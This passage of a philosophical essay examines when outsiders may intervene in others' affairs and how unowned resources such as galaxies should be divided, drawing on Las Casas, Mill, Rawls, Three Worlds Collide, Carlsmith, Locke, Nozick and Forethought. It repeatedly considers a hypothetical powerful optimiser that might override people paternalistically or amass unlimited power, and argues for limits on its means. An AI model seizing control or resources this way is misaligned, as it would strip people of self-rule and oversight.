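Sepúlveda may never have faced these arguments in full. According to *Sepúlveda on the Spanish Invasion of the Americas* (2023), he hadn't heard Las Casas speak and wrote his rejoinders from a summary by the theologian Domingo de Soto. To Carman, Soto seems reluctant to convey the full scope of Las Casas's more radical claims. The panel never announced a collective verdict, and Spanish rule continued.

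### Mill on Mormons and empire

In *On Liberty*, Mill discussed Mormon polygamy, which he detested because he thought it made women less free. A writer had proposed a "civilizade", or crusade to civilise the Mormons. Mill replied that he knew of no community with "a right to force another to be civilized". He argued that the women had entered these marriages about as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, and that the Mormons had moved to a remote place, attacked nobody and let dissatisfied people leave. He said their critics could send missionaries instead.

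Mill added that outsiders shouldn't step in as long as the people suffering under the bad law hadn't asked them for help. This is stricter than the rule about unwilling victims, since it lets the victims decide whether outsiders intervene. It works well for adults who can safely ask for help, but not for a child about to be sacrificed.

Earlier in the same book, Mill had denied this protection to whole peoples. He wrote that despotism was legitimate for governing "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and did so. He knew such rule from experience, having worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, also from 1859, he argued that the rules between civilised nations didn't cover barbarians, because barbarians wouldn't keep them in return.

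Mill's exception for barbarians could end up covering most cases, because whoever wants to take over a country also decides whether its people are barbarians, and can cite their unfamiliar customs as proof. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), the political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argues that British liberals often treated India like a child who needed a guardian. Mill thought people outgrew despotism once free discussion could improve them, but a despot is a poor judge of when that has happened. An optimiser could regard all of humanity as Mill regarded India, and it could point to a much wider gap in ability.

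Mill was more cautious about countries he considered civilised. He generally opposed sending armies to free a people from its own rulers, because people who hadn't won their freedom themselves would probably be unable to keep it. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the usual counterexamples. His argument also doesn't apply to a massacre, because the victims won't survive to learn self-government.

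### Tolerating other states

Rawls wanted to protect nonliberal peoples without calling anyone a barbarian. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined a country called Kazanistan, which reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets other people practise their religions. It doesn't attack its neighbours, it respects basic human rights such as freedom from slavery, and it consults its various groups before making decisions. Rawls called such a people "decent", and he thought liberal peoples should treat it as an equal, not merely refrain from invading it. Only "outlaw" states, which attack others or violate basic rights, lose this protection, and he reserved force against them for grave cases.

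Critics such as Kok-Chor Tan object that this gives individuals too little protection. Liberals protect individuals from the group within a country, but Rawls seems to protect the group in relations between countries. Yet a Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be prime minister has the same complaint she would have anywhere else.

Mulligan (2015), in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance*, is stricter than Rawls about which states liberal states should tolerate. Responding to John Gray's doubts about whether pluralism supports liberalism, he accepts that a person may prefer order and hierarchy to liberty in her own life. But a state that makes this choice for everyone keeps its people from leading other good lives. A religious conservative might be happier in a country that enforced her religion, but she would be freer in one that let her change her mind. Mulligan concludes that liberal states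 shouldn't tolerate states that deny people such choices.

Mulligan thinks the response should match the offence, so this need not lead to endless war. Refusing to tolerate a dog that jumps on visitors means training it, not putting it down. A liberal state could likewise criticise Kazanistan, or welcome people who left it, without sending troops.

Mulligan also distinguishes several reasons for putting up with something one could stop. The remedy may be worse than the problem, as lethal traps for noisy squirrels in an attic would be, or it may have worse side effects. It may also be wrong in itself, as silencing a hateful speaker would be if he has a right to free speech. Las Casas argued that the wars did more harm than the sacrifices they were supposed to remedy, and Vitoria argued that the pope had no right to punish the inhabitants. A very powerful agent might overcome Las Casas's objection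 by finding a way to conquer Mexico without killing anyone, but a better method wouldn't give it authority it lacked.

In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed that every state has a *responsibility to protect* its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, others may act together through the Security Council. The list is deliberately short and doesn't include bad government, false religion or polygamy.

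Non-intervention in Rwanda in 1994 is hard to defend, since killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Libya shows the risks of intervening. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force there to protect civilians, but the intervening states continued bombing until rebels had overthrown the government, and years of conflict followed. Defenders of the campaign say that civilians couldn't be safe under Muammar Gaddafi. They may be right, but then protecting people is hard to distinguish from choosing their rulers. Vitoria faced the same difficulty, since he allowed the Spaniards to replace a ruler if nothing else would end the sacrifices.

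### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

Historically, the people who discuss intervention have usually been those strong enough to carry it out. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality, shows humans both considering intervention and facing it from others.

In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human spaceship meets a species that eats its own young. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom only one can survive. The children are more like ten-year-olds than babies, and they talk and protest as their parents swallow them. The practice began when food was scarce and later became the centre of the species' morality, so that its word for "good" means eating children. The Babyeaters could now alter themselves to have one child at a time, but choose not to.

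The rule about unwilling victims seems to permit stopping the Babyeaters from killing their children. The ship's pilot wants to destroy the alien vessel and return with an army, because each year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as they have adults. If only the numbers mattered, a war that killed every adult would be worth it within about five weeks, which is a good reason to doubt that only the numbers matter. Another officer, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, points out that the rescued children will grow up wanting to eat their own, and asks whether the pilot means to exterminate the species or rule it for ever.

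Then a stronger species, the Superhappies, arrives. They have abolished suffering among themselves, and they share the pain of anyone they meet. They find human pain, embarrassment and heartbreak intolerable, and intend to eliminate all three whether or not humans agree. Akon, who leads the crew, protests that humans have chosen to live this way. The Superhappies' envoy replies that human children haven't, because a child in pain has no theory about the value of suffering and only wants it to stop.

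The Superhappies try to be fair. They offer to acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans like. The Babyeaters would have to eat only children who weren't yet conscious. To compensate them, the humans and the Superhappies would start doing the same.

*Three Worlds Collide* has two endings. In one, humanity submits. In the other, which the story presents as the true one, the crew blow up a star to cut the Superhappies' route to Earth, although many people in that system can't escape in time. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters, so humans avoid interference but leave the Babyeaters to undergo it. In a comment, Yudkowsky described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while still opposing human values, and noted that some readers had come to agree with them.

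The second ending could be mere favouritism, unless some principle permits force against the Babyeaters and forbids it against us.

| Principle | Force against the Babyeaters | Force against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any difference in values | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prevent as much suffering as possible | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leave other species alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Protect those who refuse their treatment | Allowed | Forbidden for adults, unclear for children |

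Human adults who accept ordinary pain are deciding about their own lives, so rewriting their minds would wrong them. Children are the Superhappies' best argument. Humans can't answer it by appealing to parental authority, because the Babyeaters are parents too. But human parents can claim to act as trustees when they take a child to the dentist, whereas the child whose parent eats it gets nothing. (Adult Babyeaters approve of the custom, but nobody can ask the other ninety-nine.)

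The Superhappies' remedy also goes much further than their complaint about children requires. A reader of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* suggested switching pain off by default and letting people switch it on if they chose. If that were possible, the Superhappies could protect children without altering any unwilling adults.

The principle therefore forbids what the Superhappies plan, but it doesn't protect humans from all interference, and perhaps it shouldn't. Akon wonders why human doctors only partly numb the pain of a ten-year-old with a broken finger. If the Superhappies offered a safe, complete anaesthetic and a parent refused it on the grounds that suffering builds character, the Superhappies would have a fair complaint.

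The method of rescuing the Babyeater children also matters. Some of the human crew suggest sterilising the adults and imprisoning or killing those who resist. The Superhappies' plan to delay consciousness until after the winnowing is gentler, because it would save the children from a terrible death and leave the adults much of their ritual. It would still alter a species against its will, but it is hard to think of a smaller change that would work.

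### Minding one's own species

In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, tailcalled proposed that humans could care about the abuse of human children but not of Babyeater children. Each species would then keep to its own ways, and there would be no war. Tailcalled conceded that this doesn't fit the story, whose characters care about everyone's children.

Readers of the story's third chapter, *The Super Happy People*, made a related argument for restraint, that if humans are allowed to alter a weaker species to suit human values, a stronger species is apparently allowed to do the same to humans. One of them added that countries don't usually go to war over female circumcision abroad, and thought they were right not to.

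The proposal has precedents as a truce, such as the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, which let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories and prevented a general religious war for decades. But rulers made that bargain, and Babyeater children would have no part in making one between species. Augsburg also let dissenting subjects move away. The Babyeater children run from their parents, and if one reached a human ship, a strict rule against interfering with other species would seem to require the crew to return it. Sheltering the child seems much better, and it doesn't require invading anyone.

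The thought about a stronger species is a good reason to choose rules we could accept whether we were the stronger or the weaker side, but a ban on all intervention isn't the only such rule. If human governments were torturing millions of children, we should hope someone stronger would stop them and then leave.

### Whose refusal counts

Some victims say they don't want to be rescued. Vitoria thought it made no difference if the inhabitants of the Americas all accepted human sacrifice, because nobody had the right to hand over his own life or his children's. This is convincing about children, but less so about an adult who knowingly offers himself to the gods. Mill would presumably let outsiders argue with such a man but not remove him by force.

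His consent might not be genuine, though. Vitoria rejected the claim that the inhabitants had freely accepted the Spanish king, because they didn't understand what the Spaniards were asking and the Spaniards were armed. It seems fair to apply the same test to the volunteer by asking what the priests would do if he changed his mind and whether he understands the alternatives.

Outsiders can misuse this test by explaining away any choice they dislike. The optimiser could say that Maria loves stamps only because her father did. Before overriding her, it should need some evidence of pressure besides the choice itself, such as punishment for refusing or having no way to leave. Consent also means little if someone has manufactured it. A reader of *The Super Happy People* suggested altering the Babyeater children so that they wanted to die this way or didn't suffer. Removing the suffering would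 be a real improvement, but making them want to die would mainly stop them from objecting.

Very young children can't meaningfully give or refuse consent. Another reader thought the Superhappies should be free to invite human infants to leave their parents and join them. Someone replied that a child takes years to develop a mind that could accept such an offer, so the offer wouldn't help a baby in pain at a few months old. Somebody has to judge on the infant's behalf, and the Superhappies' greater power doesn't show that they would judge better than the parents.

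Animals raise a different problem, because a gazelle doesn't consent to being eaten, and the lion's innocence doesn't matter if rescuers may also stop blameless attackers. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* asked why humans should worry about crystalline aliens when nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables. The best answer is probably that we don't understand ecosystems well enough to intervene. If people removed the predators, herds might outgrow their food and starve. That is a good reason for us to leave lions alone, but a much weaker one for an agent that understood ecosystems perfectly. Closing factory farms doesn't raise this difficulty, so if animals count as victims, the prisoner among the slow aliens had a case for closing their farms, though not for running their world.

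Steven Byrnes, in a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, expects that people will eventually be able to create sentient minds on an ordinary graphics chip at home. Abuse of such minds would be much harder to discover than child abuse, because neighbours can't hear a program scream as they sometimes hear a child. Suppose one household in 100,000 torments a million minds on its computer. Searching 100,000 homes would then save a million victims on average, which looks proportionate. But whoever could look inside every computer would have enormous power over everyone else. It would be safer to require a court's permission for each search, or to build a tool that could detect tormented minds and reveal nothing else. Either would first require a reliable way of telling whether a program suffers.

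### Conditions for using force

These cases suggest five conditions, most of which are familiar from the theory of just war:

- Someone is suffering serious harm and doesn't consent to it.
- Nothing milder would protect them, such as persuasion, refuge or trade.
- The intervention does much less harm than it prevents, including harm to bystanders.
- It is likely to succeed, and the intervener knows what will happen to the victims afterwards.
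- The intervener takes no more control than it needs to protect them, and gives it up when they are safe.

The optimiser's plan for Maria fails the first condition, because her stamps harm nobody. The conquest of Mexico clearly fails the last, because Spain went on ruling for centuries after human sacrifice had ended. It would fail even if Cortés had wanted only to end the sacrifices. This last condition matters most for an agent that nobody could force to leave. Before stepping in, such an agent would have to give others the means to end its rule.

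All five conditions rely on the idea of harm, and agents with different values disagree about what harms someone. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the Babyeaters treat a parent who spares a child as a traitor, and in some of their science fiction the heroes must exterminate monsters who don't eat their children. A sixteenth-century Spaniard might have thought that parents who kept a child from baptism were condemning it to hell, a worse harm than any priest could do with a knife. If each agent may use its own idea of harm, the rule about victims permits nearly as much intervention as the argument from wanting a different world.

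It helps to check whether anyone is actually refusing what is done to them. An outsider needs no theory of the good life to see that a Babyeater child who runs away doesn't want its parent to catch it, whereas the unbaptised child isn't running from anyone. Even the Babyeater parents recognise what their child loses, though they think the loss is justified. They love their children, and they admire the winnowing because it means overcoming that love. Their recognition of the loss makes it harder to dismiss the human objection as a matter of taste.

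But the abuser doesn't need to agree. Slaveholders often claimed that slavery was good for their slaves, but the slaves knew better, and many risked their lives to escape.

Refusal can't settle disputes about who is capable of being a victim. Someone who thinks a foetus is a person may see abortion as killing an innocent who can't object, while someone who doesn't may see only a woman making a decision about her own body. Both can accept all five conditions and still disagree about whether the first applies. A foreign power that invaded to ban or legalise abortion would impose its own answer on people who had reasonable grounds for another. Without invading, it could still argue with them or welcome anyone who wanted to leave.

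## Competing for what nobody owns

Respecting other people's spheres doesn't settle who may use places that nobody owns. As far as anyone knows, most of the universe is uninhabited, so an optimiser could stay out of Maria's garden and still take every star she can see from it.

Carlsmith's humans-who-like-paperclips raise this problem once they become successful. In the second stage of the thought experiment, they are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else, and they make their neighbours richer and healthier through trades that everybody understands and agrees to. Their numbers, wealth and political influence grow honestly until they are about to become more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith also stipulates that we know they will keep obeying the law. Nobody will lose a home or suffer inside the warehouses, and people who prefer fun to paperclips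 will have secure backyards that are enormous by today's standards, but nearly everything else within reach will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks losing distant galaxies to paperclippers would be a "catastrophic waste of potential". A footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy* puts the resources at stake at roughly twenty billion galaxies. But he also thinks this would be very different from killing everyone and taking their property, because distant galaxies aren't ours. If the paperclippers get there first by fair means, the universe contains far less joy than it could have, but it is hard to name anyone they have wronged.

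### Defending, competing and attacking

Carlsmith distinguishes three things people do for the sake of their values. They defend their own boundaries and their society's basic rules against attackers. They compete within those rules with people who want something else. And sometimes they attack other people's boundaries or the rules themselves.

Defence can justify acts that competition can't. In Carlsmith's example, if five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if that is the only way to survive. But if you are dying on the way to hospital, you may not run over five people in the road to get there in time. Your life is at stake in both cases, but the people in the road aren't attacking you. The law-abiding paperclippers aren't attacking anyone either, so blowing up their spaceships would make us the aggressors.

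Carlsmith compares the contest for the galaxies to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory. He stresses the word "uninhabited" and admits that colonialism is an uncomfortably close comparison. Such races still matter a great deal, because many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land. To judge whether such a race is fair, we need to know how anyone comes to own something that nobody owned before.

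### The first owner

In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, Locke wrote that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own body and labour. Someone who picks an apple or ploughs a field mixes their labour with it and makes it theirs without needing everyone's permission, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. A man who drinks from a river wrongs nobody, because the others still have a whole river. Locke added that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. This limit mattered much less once people agreed to value money, since gold, like paperclips, doesn't rot.

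Nozick doubted that working on something unowned is enough to make it yours. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole universe. Similarly, someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea seems to lose the juice without coming to own the sea.

The "enough, and as good" condition also threatens to rule out all ownership when supplies are limited. Suppose Zoe arrives to find nothing left to claim. Yusuf took the last piece, which left her worse off, so he had no right to it. But then Xenia, who took the piece before his, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully claim, so she had no right to hers. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, including the first.

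Nozick avoids this by weakening the condition. Zoe can complain only if she is worse off because she may no longer use what was once open to everyone, and even then the owner may compensate her. Losing the chance to own something isn't enough. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nozick expected such cases to be rare, because private property makes a society so productive that even people without land usually live better than they would if all land had stayed open.

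According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, critics object that the first owner then keeps nearly all the benefit of something no human made. Some theories therefore require owners to leave others enough for a decent life. Henry George and Hillel Steiner would give each person an equally valuable share and have anyone who takes more compensate the others. Michael Otsuka would give larger shares to people with fewer natural advantages, so that everyone has an equally good opportunity for well-being. At the other extreme, libertarians such as Murray Rothbard set no limit.

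A hypothetical case shows how far these answers differ. Two groups of ten people land on an uninhabited island with 100 equal plots, which they will all depend on. One group, the paperclippers, likes paperclips and grows to 100 people, while the other stays at ten. Living off open land is worth a fifth of a private plot to each person, a decent life takes half a plot, and people in the smaller group need twice as much land as paperclippers to live equally well. The table shows the most land the paperclippers could take under each rule.

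| Rule | Paperclip group | Others | What the others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 0 | Nothing, if they are slower |
| Nozick's condition | 98 | 2 | The value of open land |
| A decent share | 95 | 5 | Half a plot each |
| Equal shares for everyone alive | 91 | 9 | 10 of 110 shares |
| Equal opportunity for well-being | 83 | 17 | A double share each |
| Equal shares, with a charge for growth | 50 | 50 | Their share before the growth |

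(Locke's condition, read strictly, would let nobody claim a plot permanently if newcomers kept arriving.)

The charge for growth comes from the economist Tideman's *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*. If nations share the earth equally per head, one that grows faster than average shrinks everyone else's future share. Tideman would charge it for that loss, minus the benefits of a larger population, such as more books and inventions. The table assumes no such benefits, so the charge fully offsets the others' drop from 50 plots to 9. But this leaves each paperclipper with half a plot and each of the others with five, and the paperclippers' children never chose to belong to a large group. Without the charge, though, any group could enlarge its claim by having more children, or, if its members were machines, by copying them.

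Apart from the charge for growth, every rule in the table lets paperclips cover more than four-fifths of the island. None of the rules depends on what the plots are used for. Even an equal division might not last, since the paperclippers are rich and the others may want to sell. Nozick does restrict purchases, because someone who may not claim all the world's water may not buy it all either. But this restriction protects people from being worse off, and the others could be very comfortable on an island full of paperclips. As *Natural Resources* points out, egalitarians typically want equal shares of the benefits of resources, not of the resources themselves. The paperclippers could therefore use every plot and pay rent, which would be fair to their neighbours but would not prevent the waste.

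Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has a right to an equal share. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012), Eric Mack argues that nobody has this right by nature. *You own yourself and nothing else* argues more radically that nobody has yet met Locke's condition, so nobody owns any natural resources. That would defeat a claim to the galaxies, but also Maria's claim to the land under her house.

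### Surrounded by other people's property

A secure backyard may be worth little if someone else controls everything around it. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, discuss a case of Mack's in which people form a ring around someone without touching her. They claim no land, but she can't leave without pushing past them, which would violate their rights over their own bodies. Paperclippers who filled the space around the solar system with warehouses could trap everyone in much the same way.

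Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that justice must limit how people *use* resources as well as what they own. Otherwise someone could wreck most of the world without doing an injustice, as long as they never claimed to own it. An agent that dismantled stars without claiming them would still have to leave others a fair chance to use what remained.

Someone also has to decide what counts as unclaimed. Locke wrote of the "vacant places of America" and called its uncultivated land waste, although he knew people lived there. He allowed that a deer belonged to the Indian who killed it, but on his theory hunting in a forest didn't make the forest anyone's property. A paperclipper could use the same reasoning about a nature reserve, or about a galaxy whose inhabitants preferred to leave it as they found it. An agent that wants to take something therefore shouldn't judge whether it is unclaimed.

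### What one may do about it

Those who dread a universe of paperclips may certainly try persuasion. The humans-who-like-paperclips are people, and some of them might come to prefer music.

They may also try to outcompete the paperclippers by working harder or saving more. If two groups start equally rich, and one's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the other's grows by 2 per cent, the first will be ten times as rich as the second after about 236 years. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether people with altruistic values might come to control most resources in this way, since they have more reason to save for the distant future. It warns that patient people may also be selfish or badly mistaken. People who give up leisure, friendship and music to keep pace with the paperclippers may also have little left that is worth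 spreading to the galaxies.

Voting is legitimate too, unless people use it to meddle in each other's spheres, for example by banning making paperclips at home. A law about galaxies that nobody owns wouldn't do that. The other groups should still be careful, because the paperclippers will soon be able to outvote them and could then reserve every galaxy for paperclips.

Whether a tax takes the paperclippers' property depends on which theory of ownership is right. If everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, a charge on their use only collects what the users already owe. Steiner argues in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009) that these claims entitle each person to an unconditional grant of capital at the start of life, which the others could spend on joy. But if Nozick is right, the paperclippers owe nothing beyond compensation for any loss. A special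 tax on paperclips is harder to defend than a general charge because it singles people out for their values. Raz would probably still allow it, as he allowed taxes on gambling.

The most promising option is to agree on rules before anyone is in a position to take nearly everything. For example, a law could cap any group's share of new territory, or require everyone to leave most galaxies alone for a few thousand years while people think. Carlsmith sets aside the question of why the political order would let the paperclippers take so much. If a cap applied to everyone, and the paperclippers had a fair say in making it, enforcing it would be defence rather than aggression. But a rule that is general on paper can still obviously target one group, so supporters of the cap should ask whether they would keep it if their own group were the one growing.

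### A lawful future without joy

Carlsmith doesn't think minimal liberal rules, such as respect for property and democratic lawmaking, are enough for a good future. Everyone could obey them while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. In his example, sentient creatures gradually lose their property or die out because they can't compete, although nobody breaks a law.

Suppose unfeeling machines can do any job for less than it costs to feed a person, and people sell all their land to pay their bills. Nozick's condition would help them, because they would be worse off than if the land had stayed open. The condition wouldn't help if each generation chose to have fewer children, or if people willingly replaced their minds with more efficient ones that felt nothing. Nobody would have a complaint in either case, even though eventually nobody would be left.

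Carlsmith thinks that people who care about joy and love must also actively promote them, and need enough power to keep joy and love in existence. An optimiser could agree, since it also thinks it needs power to promote its values. If "enough" means as much as possible, this looks like the same argument as the one from wanting a different world.

The aim doesn't have to be unlimited, however. Someone who wants joy to survive somewhere could be satisfied with one galaxy out of twenty billion, while someone who wants as much joy as possible will never have enough but can still pursue it by fair means. How much power an agent wants is a separate question from what it may do to get it, and Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't require an agent to violate anyone's property rights.

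The temptation to cheat grows with the stakes, though. Forethought considers the argument that you should seek as much power as you can if nearly everyone else's values would waste the future. It replies that someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime, but in this example the future would still have only about a millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If people, aliens and AIs would instead tend to reach the same good values, the future is already worth far more, and ordinary efforts to make it safer or better probably do more good.

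This is sensible advice for almost everyone, but Forethought makes an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their power. A very capable optimiser can do that, so only a limit on the means it may use would restrain it.

### Dividing the galaxies

*Convergence and Compromise* is part of *Better Futures*, a series about how to make the future very good rather than just survivable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on which ones. They are more hopeful about trade between people who continue to disagree.

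The simplest bargain is to divide the territory. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority everything else, and both would get nearly all they wanted. The humans who like paperclips could make a similar offer. If they left one galaxy to people who like fun, they would lose about a twenty-billionth of their paperclips.

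Two groups can also use the same resources for different purposes. Suppose the paperclippers own 90 star systems and want only the metal, while the others own 10 and want only the starlight. If the others trade all their metal for all the paperclippers' starlight, each side gets everything it cares about in all 100 systems. In Forethought's example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom build a society that is both very blissful and very wise.

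Compromise achieves much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If the paperclippers need all the starlight to run their factories, the others can offer them little, and the split stays close to 90/10. Similar values can even make trade harder. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so neither has much use for what the other would build. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

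In such cases the result depends mainly on what each side has to bargain with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims, altruists might make up one in 100 of the people who keep wanting more resources however much they have. If resources were divided equally among the people who keep wanting more, the altruists would control about 1 per cent, even if they all agreed on the right values.

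Some preferences rule out a peaceful division. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, from April 2026, one participant contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who want radically different successors to replace us. The two groups could take different galaxies if the first group only wants humanity to continue somewhere. If the first group can't accept successors existing anywhere, no division will satisfy it, and it has a meddling preference about the rest of the universe.

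Threats could ruin even a good bargain. Someone might threaten to create suffering unless others hand over their galaxies, and might carry out the threat if they refuse. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for joy does good. If people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99 per cent for joy, the result is worse than an empty universe. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

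Trade also does nothing for values that nobody with power holds. If only a few people control the future, fewer points of view are represented in the bargaining. A majority can also ban something that matters enormously to a minority. People who would settle today for a comfortable life and a small share of space might want whole galaxies once they are rich enough to think about owning them. An early agreement could therefore satisfy them with much less, although they would know less about what they really wanted when they made it.
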